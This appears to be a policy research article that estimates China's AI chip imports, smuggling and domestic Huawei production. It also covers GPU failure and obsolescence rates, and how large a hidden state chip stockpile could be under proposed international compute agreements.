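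A licence only sets a maximum number of chips, and some buyers had two licences. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the ride-hailing company Didi had approval for 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, and that ByteDance had approval for about 75,000 from each. The companies may have wanted a choice of supplier, with no plan to buy both lots.

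Deliveries were slow to start. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports. By May about ten companies had clearance but no chips, and in July another official said shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion of H200 revenue from China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia has since halted all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

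Far more H200s seem to have reached Hong Kong but not the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage there, waiting for Beijing to let them in (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Beijing has held back approval for large volumes because it is reluctant to depend more on American technology. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there count as exports to China but don't appear in the mainland's import records. Customs data would therefore show a gap even without smuggling.

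The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia booked at most about $3.5 billion of H200 revenue from China in the only two quarters when it made sales there. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips, or Nvidia may have booked some sales under customers elsewhere. The two sources could also be wrong. If they are right, the stock in Hong Kong is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025, and nobody had reported its size before.

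The Hong Kong stock also suggests that a government can keep chips from its own industry even when companies badly want them. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing let several large internet companies have about 10,000 chips each but kept most of the stock out of the mainland, though CNA also reports that small quantities got through by indirect routes.

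ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, twice the number of H20s sold before the ban. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, and the combined list price of the order is above $35 billion. If the cards need no licence, a disclosure like the committee's won't include them.

### Huawei's foreign dies and memory

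Huawei built most of its recent Ascend AI chips from parts it had obtained abroad. The main part is the die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Ascend 910B has one die and the 910C has two.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), reports that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei. Export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so the orders went through an intermediary, Sophgo. Epoch AI, which calls Sophgo a shell company, puts the 2024 purchases at roughly $500 million.

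Chinese companies bought much of the memory legally, just before US export controls took effect. BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly overall. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signalling the restriction for months beforehand.

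Each 910C uses eight of these stacks, so seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 chips, or about 540,000 H100e if one in five chips fails during packaging. One month of legal purchases therefore provided enough memory for almost as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought in through 2025.

The stocks of dies and memory roughly matched. Both Ascend models use four memory stacks per die, so 2.9 million dies require 11.6 million stacks. With the same packaging losses, these dies and stacks would make about 1.2 million 910Cs, or 900,000 H100e.

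Chinese firms have also bought manufacturing equipment ahead of controls. When the United States restricts a tool, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. CXMT, China's main memory maker, stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which did not happen.

Huawei would have had about 45 million gigabytes of foreign memory left at the start of 2026 if, as Epoch AI assumes, it received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million gigabytes. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, of which about 97 million went into finished chips and the rest was lost in packages that failed. The remaining memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

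That remainder is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. If 30 per cent of packages fail instead of 20, the leftover memory is enough for only 150,000 chips. If Huawei got 90 per cent of the stacks, the leftover memory is enough for 410,000.

Epoch AI also adds 150,000 chips to its figure because it thinks smuggled memory went into the 2025 chips and left part of the stockpile unused. It infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had earlier accused the same distributors of sending China non-working chips with HBM attached, but by September 2025 they believed this trade had stopped.

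### Why stored parts matter

A count of finished chips would miss all of these parts. A chip registry starts with the finished component, so it leaves out a die without memory, which can't run a model. But a government that has dies, memory and a packaging line can assemble more chips after the inspectors have agreed on a baseline.

Parts are also much easier to store. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on one wafer, the silicon disc on which a foundry makes them, so 2.9 million dies would fill roughly 36,000 wafers. At 25 wafers to a box, that is roughly 1,500 boxes, which would fit in one storeroom. The 1.2 million finished chips would need around 145,000 eight-chip servers, weighing some 19,000 tonnes if each weighed as much as an H100 server.

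Dies are also cheaper than smuggled chips. Huawei paid about $170 per die, while Chinese buyers paid more than $20,000 for a smuggled H100. An investigator looking for suspiciously large payments would be less likely to notice an order for dies.

Some dies are probably already in storage for lack of memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to assemble 805,000 Ascends in 2025, but calculated that it could have assembled 1,175,000 with enough HBM. If SMIC made the dies anyway, logic dies for up to 370,000 chips were left over. Huawei could then finish those chips with secretly delivered memory, without any extra work at the foundry that outsiders might notice.

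Inspectors could try to use a country's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to estimate the maximum number of chips it could build, since 8 million stacks are enough for at most a million 910Cs. But that limit would not cover Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, which apparently uses a slower, more plentiful memory related to the kind in phones and laptops. The 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei aims it at reading users' prompts, a stage that depends more on arithmetic.

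### What Chinese factories can make

Published figures for Huawei's output have differed by a factor of four, even for a year already under way. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, said SMIC was expected to make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total for 2025 at 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure is based on no growth in SMIC's production since 2024 and excludes chips built from TSMC's dies. A negotiator who used the lower figure as a baseline might have accepted a declaration that omitted three-quarters of the year's chips.

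For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from earlier years | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These chips amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship that year. The number of Ascends nearly doubles from 2025, but their total computing power grows much less, because a 950 has about half the peak computing power of an H100, while a 910C has about three-quarters. Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, probably because large dies are more likely to have defects and SMIC's process produces more defects than TSMC's. Moolenaar predicted such a step backwards in a December 2025 letter, which The Straits Times described in *US lawmaker demands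 details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast much lower production, with Huawei able to make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 once the foreign memory was gone. That is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, so the two analyses imply similar Chinese HBM output. They differ on everything else in the table. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models.

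The same analysis estimates that with enough memory, Huawei could make far more chips, over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the year. It would also require 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the entire 2024 stockpile, and no known source could supply that many. The higher figure therefore measures SMIC's capacity to make dies, and it shows how much extra memory would raise Huawei's output.

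Epoch AI expects memory to remain the main limit for some years. It estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Output could reach 12 to 18 million a year by 2030, but only if China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and devotes 30 per cent of them to HBM. Some outside estimates put China's 2030 capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month.

Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a design it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend with this design is due in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's. It has tried the technique on a phone chip, which is much smaller and cooler than an AI chip. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes for phone chips, only 12 per cent of dies measuring about 800 square millimetres would work, and about 1 per cent of two-die stacks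 would.

Huawei is projected to produce more computing power in 2028 alone than the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, even though its 2028 output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's comparisons with Nvidia are useful for judging competition, but they can make Chinese output look too small to matter for a hidden stockpile.

### What foreign suppliers know, and what only the producer knows

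Foreign companies have records of most of what China imported. Nvidia and AMD know how many finished chips they sold, TSMC knows how many dies it made, and Samsung knows how many memory stacks it shipped. The records may name the wrong customer, as they did with Sophgo, but the quantities should be right.

No foreign company has production records for parts made in China. SMIC knows how many Ascend wafers it starts and what share of the dies work, CXMT knows the same about its memory, and Huawei knows how many packages pass the final test. Outsiders must estimate each number, and an error in any of them carries through to their estimate of total chip output.

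A foundry's yield, the share of its dies that work, is especially easy to misstate. Suppose a foundry makes 2 million dies and 60 per cent of them work. If it reports a yield of 50 per cent, it can set aside 200,000 good dies and record them as scrap. Outsiders would struggle to disprove the lower figure, because published estimates of SMIC's yields are guesses.

The total number of wafers is a little easier to bound, since foreign toolmakers know which machines they sold. But SMIC needs only a small share of its advanced capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies a year, and it uses much of the rest for phone processors. An outside observer couldn't tell which of the two chips it was making. Huawei is also building its own factories and has set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools, so the toolmakers' records will become less useful.

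Sales by China's other chip designers are more visible, because some of these companies publish accounts or are preparing to list their shares. ChinaTalk estimates that nine of them have sold about 1.2 million chips. These are mostly weak chips, together equal to only around 200,000 H100e, compared with 700,000 for Huawei. Such accounts cover commercial sales, so a government could keep chips out of any published figure by taking them directly from a state-backed factory.

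### China's total computing stock

ChinaTalk has estimated China's computing power in two ways. The first adds up the supply: about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. (A companion article puts the total at 2.7 million.) Only the chips located in China, about 1.8 million H100e, could go into a hidden stock there.

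An official Chinese figure is similar, although its meaning is uncertain. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that claims 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an H100 performs about one petaflop at 16-bit precision. The figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations, and half that if it counts 8-bit operations.

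The second method starts from China's AI workload. ChinaTalk estimates that running models for users keeps about 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. Because these chips are idle for part of the day, it divides that figure by 55 per cent to get 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. It then assumes that only 20 per cent of China's whole fleet is in use at a given time, which gives a total of 2.8 million.

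The agreement between the two totals is weaker support than it looks, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips and dividing it by the active share of the fleet counts some of the idleness twice. Training uses an average of about 34,000 H100e over the year, which brings the active total to 271,000. If that is 20 per cent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, half the published estimate. A share of 10 per cent would bring it back to 2.7 million.

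The two methods also treat rented chips differently. The supply estimate includes them explicitly. The demand estimate counts work wherever Chinese companies do it, but then applies an activity rate for chips that China has bought, including those still in transit or held in reserve. A company that rents a server in Malaysia by the hour will probably use it at a much higher rate. If rented chips do a large part of the work, the demand estimate needs a separate activity rate for them, and the number of chips in China could be higher or lower than the combined total suggests.

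A hidden reserve would not show up in the demand estimate, because stored chips do no work. In its central estimate, ChinaTalk already assumes that about 2.2 million H100e beyond the minimum are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. If a government had put 300,000 H100e in a warehouse, the estimated workload would be the same. The true activity rate would be a couple of percentage points lower, while ChinaTalk's range for that rate runs from 10 to 30 per cent.

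## How long stockpiled chips stay useful

Chips in a hidden stockpile lose value in three ways: they break, newer chips outperform them, and their makers stop supplying spare parts and software. These can happen independently, so a chip can work perfectly but be years behind the best, or be nearly new but unusable because no replacement board is available.

### Interruptions and dead chips

Estimates of chip failure rates often start from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3. Over 54 days, a training job on about 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops and attributed 58.7 per cent of the other 419, or about 246, to the GPUs. If each of these GPU-related stops had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have been losing GPUs at a rate of about 10 per cent a year.

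But Meta was counting how often the job stopped, not how many chips it discarded. In synchronous training, all the GPUs work through each step together, so a fault in one halts the other 16,000. Engineers then restart from a saved copy of the model, sometimes on the same hardware. Despite the 466 stops, the job spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

Estimates of how many faults leave the hardware usable vary a lot. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a faster way to restart training, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs where the figure was 73 per cent. Not all the remaining failures mean a dead chip, since many GPUs only need a reset. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for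 855 days. Resets and reboots cleared most errors, and the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time. Engineers replaced the GPUs whose memory repairs kept failing.

A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, compared with nearly 4 for Llama 3. Faults in the GPU itself, mostly in its high-bandwidth memory, caused about 32 per cent of the interruptions in the newer job. At eight GPUs per server, these GPU faults amount to 3.3 a year for every 100 GPUs, or 5.2 if every fault in a category that mixes GPU connections with storage drives is included.

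Permanent losses should be lower than that, because one bad machine can stop a job many times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. But Salpekar and colleagues also report that a job with 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many failures per server as on the smaller job, so a rate from one cluster may not apply to a larger one.

The most direct count of dead chips comes from a much smaller and older set. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand V100s for a year. Nvidia released the V100 two generations before the H100. They recorded 58 incidents, but only eight required a new part: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. One failure among 128 GPUs is compatible with a true annual rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent. Cao and colleagues had also stress-tested the chips and discarded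 the weak ones before starting, which would lower the measured failure rate.

An annual loss of 5 per cent therefore looks reasonable for chips in a well-run data centre, and perhaps a little pessimistic.

### When a whole batch goes bad

Estimates that assume a constant failure rate can be badly wrong if the chips share a defect. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered service in 2013 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that Titan at first had about one GPU failure a week, equal to 0.3 per cent of its GPUs a year. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day, each with one GPU, a rate equal to almost a quarter of the machine a year.

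Investigators found a manufacturing fault on the circuit card, not in the GPU chip. Heat made it worse, and GPUs high in a rack failed sooner than those lower down. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs. Zimmer and colleagues then modelled the new GPUs as failing at one per day (about 4 per cent a year) and the 9,188 old ones at five per day (about 20 per cent a year). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) later analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of service and also found that reliability depended on how well the machine shed heat.

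Anyone who had measured Titan's failure rate in its first two years would have wrongly forecast a very long life. A state that bought its chips in a few large lots could make the same mistake if they shared a hidden fault, and the fault would probably show up sooner if the state skimped on cooling to keep a site inconspicuous.

### Chips in storage

There is very little evidence on AI chips that have sat unpowered for years, and all the failure rates above come from machines in use. Stored chips avoid the heat that wore out Titan's cards, so a dry warehouse at a steady temperature should preserve them much better than a data centre would. This is inferred from how the parts work rather than measured. Moisture can still corrode connectors, batteries run down, and solid-state drives slowly lose data without power. Most of these parts are cheap to replace, but repairing corrosion inside a GPU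 board is not.

Storage also postpones early failures. A factory defect that would normally appear in the first weeks of use will not appear until the server is switched on, possibly after the warranty has run out. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of new accelerators whose availability rose from 86.3 per cent in the first month to 98.3 per cent in the last, with much of the improvement coming from better fault detection. A state that took 60,000 servers out of storage at once would have to find and fix such faults under time pressure and in secret. It could lower the risk by running a sample from each lot every few months, but the warehouse would then need some power and staff.

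### Repairs, spare parts and software

The annual loss depends heavily on whether failed hardware can be repaired. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If each failure permanently disabled a different machine, a cluster would lose 22 to 46 per cent of its machines in a year. The engineers who ran the *SIGMA* cluster also found that the outside company servicing the accelerators was the main limit on repair time.

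A state with a hidden stock probably can't turn to the vendor for repairs, and Nvidia already refuses to service smuggled systems. The state could train its own technicians and strip broken servers for parts, which works best if the stock contains many copies of a few models. In *DumpsterCluster*, seven of the eight dead components were ordinary processors and network cards, which are easy to buy. Specialised boards are harder to replace. The US government's Titan supercomputer was only three and a half years old when its K20X GPUs began failing. Nvidia no longer made them, so replacements had to come from parts that were tracked down or specially manufactured.

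A mixed stock of smuggled Nvidia servers and domestic chips would be harder to maintain. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta, despite its experience, had to work through new kinds of failure when it added AMD's MI350X to a fleet of Nvidia GPUs. The rate of training failures has more than halved since its peak. Meta tracks that rate separately from the rate at which it replaces hardware, a distinction the Llama 3 interruption count doesn't make.

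Software support lasts longer than the supply of parts. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, its programming toolkit, in 2025, about eight years after the chip appeared, but owners could keep using older versions. New tools are increasingly written for newer chips, so engineers have to adapt them or write their own, as Cao and colleagues did for their V100s. An isolated military cluster can skip many of the security updates that a public cloud needs.

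### Falling behind newer chips

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) finds that developers have kept using each recent chip generation to train frontier models for roughly four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The institute expected developers to keep using Hoppers for frontier training throughout 2026. It expected them to stop using later generations for this after fewer years, because Nvidia had gone from releasing a new generation every two or three years to releasing one roughly every year.

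The four-year figure comes from companies that could buy better chips. They stopped using the old ones in their largest training runs because the better chips did the job more cheaply, but most of the old chips could still have trained a model. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. That extra cost is a serious handicap for a business, but a government might be willing to pay it.

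An Nvidia chip generation has tended to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction, according to Epoch AI. This pattern follows largely from how fast the world adds new chips. Chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at a constant rate and few chips are retired, the total installed soon grows at about the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. In 2025 the total tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate, while new installations grew 2.7 times.

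The largest single sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI found that the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for four years, a cluster that matches today's record would then be less than 1 per cent as powerful as the new record holder.

Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. By IFP's specifications, an eight-chip H200 server performs about 1.6 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic per kilowatt, and a B200 server about 2.5. Running 500,000 H100e would take about 640 megawatts with H200s and 390 with B200s, before cooling. A company would weigh the electricity saved against the price of new chips. A covert project also has to consider how much power it uses, because it needs to hide the supply.

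Very old chips can perform much worse than their peak speed suggests. The 128 V100s in the *DumpsterCluster* have about twice the peak 16-bit speed of eight H100s, but on a language model with 70 billion parameters they produced only a thirteenth as many tokens per second and used around 30 times as much energy per token. The model is too big for one V100's memory, so it has to be split across a long chain of chips that the data must pass through. On a model with 8 billion parameters, which needs far less splitting, the same 128 chips outperformed seven H100s. A state that plans to keep its stock for a decade should therefore care about memory and networking at least as much as peak speed.

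### What accounting lives measure

Investors have argued over how long AI chips last because the answer affects reported profits. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its assumed useful life, so a $30,000 chip reduces profits by $5,000 a year if the assumed life is six years and by $15,000 a year if it is two. The large cloud companies have mostly used five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic and that the longer lives were inflating earnings. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumed life to five and a half.

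The dispute is mainly about how long a chip earns enough to justify its space and electricity. Burry could be right about that even if nearly every chip still works after six years. Resale prices offer some evidence. Cao and colleagues found that a V100 with a launch price of $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026, while a version of the A100 had fallen from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. They fitted both declines with the curve

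P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age, τ sets the time scale, and a β above 1 means that the percentage loss speeds up with age. The fitted curves reach half the launch price after about three and a half years for the V100 and nearly five for the A100. There were hardly any bulk second-hand sales in the first three years, so the early part of each curve is mostly a guess.

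A chip that costs $60 can still be too expensive to run. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at Chinese electricity prices, the three-year cost of the 70-billion-parameter model is $0.12 per million tokens on V100s and $0.08 on H100s. Electricity accounts for $0.07 of the V100 figure. A company that can get H100s would scrap its V100s rather than use them for this work, particularly if it is short of data centre space.

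If buying a new chip might expose the whole project, a state hiding chips from inspectors has to compare an old chip with no chip at all, so even one that loses money on every token is worth running. Secret programmes don't usually have to show a return on capital. The chips could stay in service until hidden electricity or spare parts ran out, perhaps well beyond six years.

### A stock of 500,000 H100e after four years

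Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100e at a time when the world has 20 million, so that it holds 2.5 per cent of the total. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the surviving stock fails each year, the state never replaces it, and the world total grows 2.5 times a year. After t years, the state's share is

2.5% × (0.95 ÷ 2.5)^t

| Years | Surviving hidden stock (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | Hidden share |
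|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 20 million | 2.5% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 50 million | 0.95% |
| 2 | 451,000 | 125 million | 0.36% |
| 3 | 429,000 | 313 million | 0.14% |
| 4 | 407,000 | 781 million | 0.05% |

The state's share falls by a factor of 48, almost entirely because stocks elsewhere grow. Even if no chips failed, the state would have only 0.06 per cent after four years. If 20 per cent failed each year, the rate for Titan's old GPUs, it would have about 205,000 H100e, or 0.03 per cent.

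The growth assumption matters much more, and it probably can't hold for four years. Even at the efficiency of a B200 server, 781 million H100e would draw over 600 gigawatts, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States. Chips will become more efficient, but growth may well slow. If the world total doubled each year, the hidden share after four years would be 0.13 per cent, and with growth of 50 per cent a year it would be 0.4 per cent.

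An international agreement could greatly change this result, because the 2.5-fold growth comes from companies buying as many chips as they can. If an agreement froze the world's stock at 20 million chips, the surviving 407,000 would still be 2 per cent of it. If the declared chips also failed at 5 per cent a year and nobody replaced them, the hidden share would stay at 2.5 per cent indefinitely. An old hidden stock therefore keeps its relative value best under the agreements that restrict computing most tightly.

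### Better algorithms on old chips

The stock can stay useful even as its share of the world's computing power falls. The 407,000 H100e left after four years would still be about 25 times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. If researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation, each surviving chip becomes more useful.

If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, each chip would do the work of 16 after four years. The remaining stock would then match 6.5 million H100e running the original algorithms, 13 times what the state started with. The halving rate is illustrative, since algorithmic progress differs between tasks and is hard to measure. Algorithmic improvement of just over 5 per cent a year would offset the assumed chip failures.

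Better engineering can also get more training out of the same hardware. Salpekar and colleagues changed how a training job recovers from faults, so that one failed server no longer stops the whole cluster. They calculate that with about 100,000 GPUs, this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent, which is like having 1.8 times as many chips.

Some improvements don't transfer to old chips. Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Hoppers can store a model in 4-bit form to save memory, but they must do the arithmetic at the slower 8-bit speed. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster gives 70 per cent as much training performance per dollar as a B300 cluster when both use 8-bit numbers, but only 20 per cent if developers learn to train fully in 4 bits. IFP knew of no developer doing so at scale in late 2025, and past changes of number format took three or four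 years to spread.

Better algorithms don't restore the state's relative position, because rivals with 2,000 times as much computing power can use them too. Those rivals may also find them sooner, since they can run more experiments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A four-year-old stock would therefore be close to useless to a government that wants to match the leading developers.

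If the concern is a particular dangerous capability, such as helping to design a weapon, the share hardly matters. The computation needed to reach that capability falls as methods improve, while the hidden stock shrinks by only a few per cent a year. A stock that was too small when the state hid it could therefore become large enough later, even if the state acquires no more chips.

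## Scenario models of a state's hidden stock

A government could build a hidden stock of chips from smuggled chips, lawful purchases and the output of its own factories. Nobody has observed a government doing this, so estimates of the stock's possible size come from models of what a determined state might attempt. The earliest of these models is old enough to compare with what has happened since.

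### A forecast from 2023

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought that only hundreds of controlled chips would be smuggled into China that year (*AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). They then asked how many chips "China-linked actors" could obtain in 2025 if those actors sought large quantities and the United States took no new steps to stop them. The term covered people with ties to China's government, military or intelligence services, including those with only the government's tacit approval, so the scenario was closer to a state programme than to the commercial smuggling in most court cases.

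Grunewald and Aird costed two ways of smuggling chips into China. Shell companies in several countries could place many small orders with Nvidia's distributors, which would bring in about 1,500 chips in 2025. Or a few real cloud companies could act as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send most of the chips on to China, which would bring in about 14,000. They estimated that the cost of smuggling would reduce the computing power bought per dollar by 20 per cent for the shell companies and 3 per cent for the cloud fronts, so the same computing power would cost 25 per cent and 3 per cent more.

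Their overall estimate for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95 per cent interval from 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later median for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times the central forecast and above the top of the interval. The later figure is also an estimate, but Epoch AI's documented cases alone total 157,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, before any allowance for undetected smuggling. The United States also added countermeasures after 2023, which should have pushed the true number below the forecast.

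The forecast did better on routes than on quantities. Its ten likely transit countries included Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Indonesia, all of which appear in later cases or investigations, and its cloud fronts closely resemble the allegations about Megaspeed. Its number was low partly because Grunewald and Aird deliberately marked it down, in part from a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. They also expected sellers to vet bulk buyers more strictly. In the Super Micro case, a board member of the seller allegedly helped the buyer get past vetting.

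The interval spanned a factor of more than 1,000 and its upper end was still too low, which is a good reason to be suspicious of narrower intervals. A single miss is weak evidence, though, and doesn't show that later models are also too low.

The cost estimates matter less for a state than for a trader. At the $35,000 per chip implied by the server order in the Lui case, 500,000 H100s would cost $17.5 billion, and a 25 per cent premium would add about $4.4 billion. A large government could afford that. The estimates assume that smugglers charge only enough to break even, so a government that bought from dealers during a shortage would pay much more.

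### How much Plan A assumes China could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, includes the most detailed published model of a covert project. The scenario is subtitled "Plan A" because it recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit.

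In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says its forecasters expect the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. Most chips are in data centres that use a power plant's worth of electricity, and inspectors would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. The median is 1.5 million H100e. A reader quotes this range in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post by a member of the project. In a separate part of the scenario, where China does cheat, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100e when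 the world has about 200 million.

These figures look inconsistent until they are all expressed as shares of the 200 million H100e that the scenario expects at the start of 2029:

| Figure | Share of world total | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Branch in which China cheats | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Upper end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
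| Remainder if inspectors find 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

The widely repeated figure of 98.5 per cent is close to the worst case for inspectors. In the median case they would find over 99 per cent. The covert project in the cheating branch has only a third of the median stock. This may be partly because the median doesn't yet allow for detection, as a reply in the same discussion points out.

The interval covers the quantity that China could acquire "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". American intelligence might still strongly suspect that a stock of that size existed, and the agreement would then depend on how the two governments responded.

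Two of the model's conditions favour the inspectors. The first is that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently, which is demanding given that it took three years to extend its licence requirement from the countries it listed in 2023 to Malaysia and Singapore. The second is that diversion begins only a year before the deal. But China already has a stock of smuggled chips, and a state would probably see an agreement coming. Plans for the American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, and treaty negotiations would be far harder to keep secret.

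The result also depends on the world total. If the total is about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, it must double each year to reach 200 million two years later. Sales have recently grown faster than that. If the world total were larger, the same hidden stock would be a smaller share of it, but the state would also have more chips to divert.

*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that Larsen and his co-authors had different intuitions about how to model covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The interval is therefore better read as the judgement of a few careful forecasters than as a measurement.

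### An agreement with much lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, has proposed an agreement under which a much smaller hidden stock would matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual multiplications and additions a chip performs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site.

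The number of chips needed to reach a limit is

chips = total operations ÷ (speed of one chip × share of time doing useful work × seconds)

If training uses 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second, a cluster of 16 H100s needs 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The cap on unmonitored clusters therefore fits the training limits fairly well, since the largest permitted cluster would take years to complete a prohibited run.

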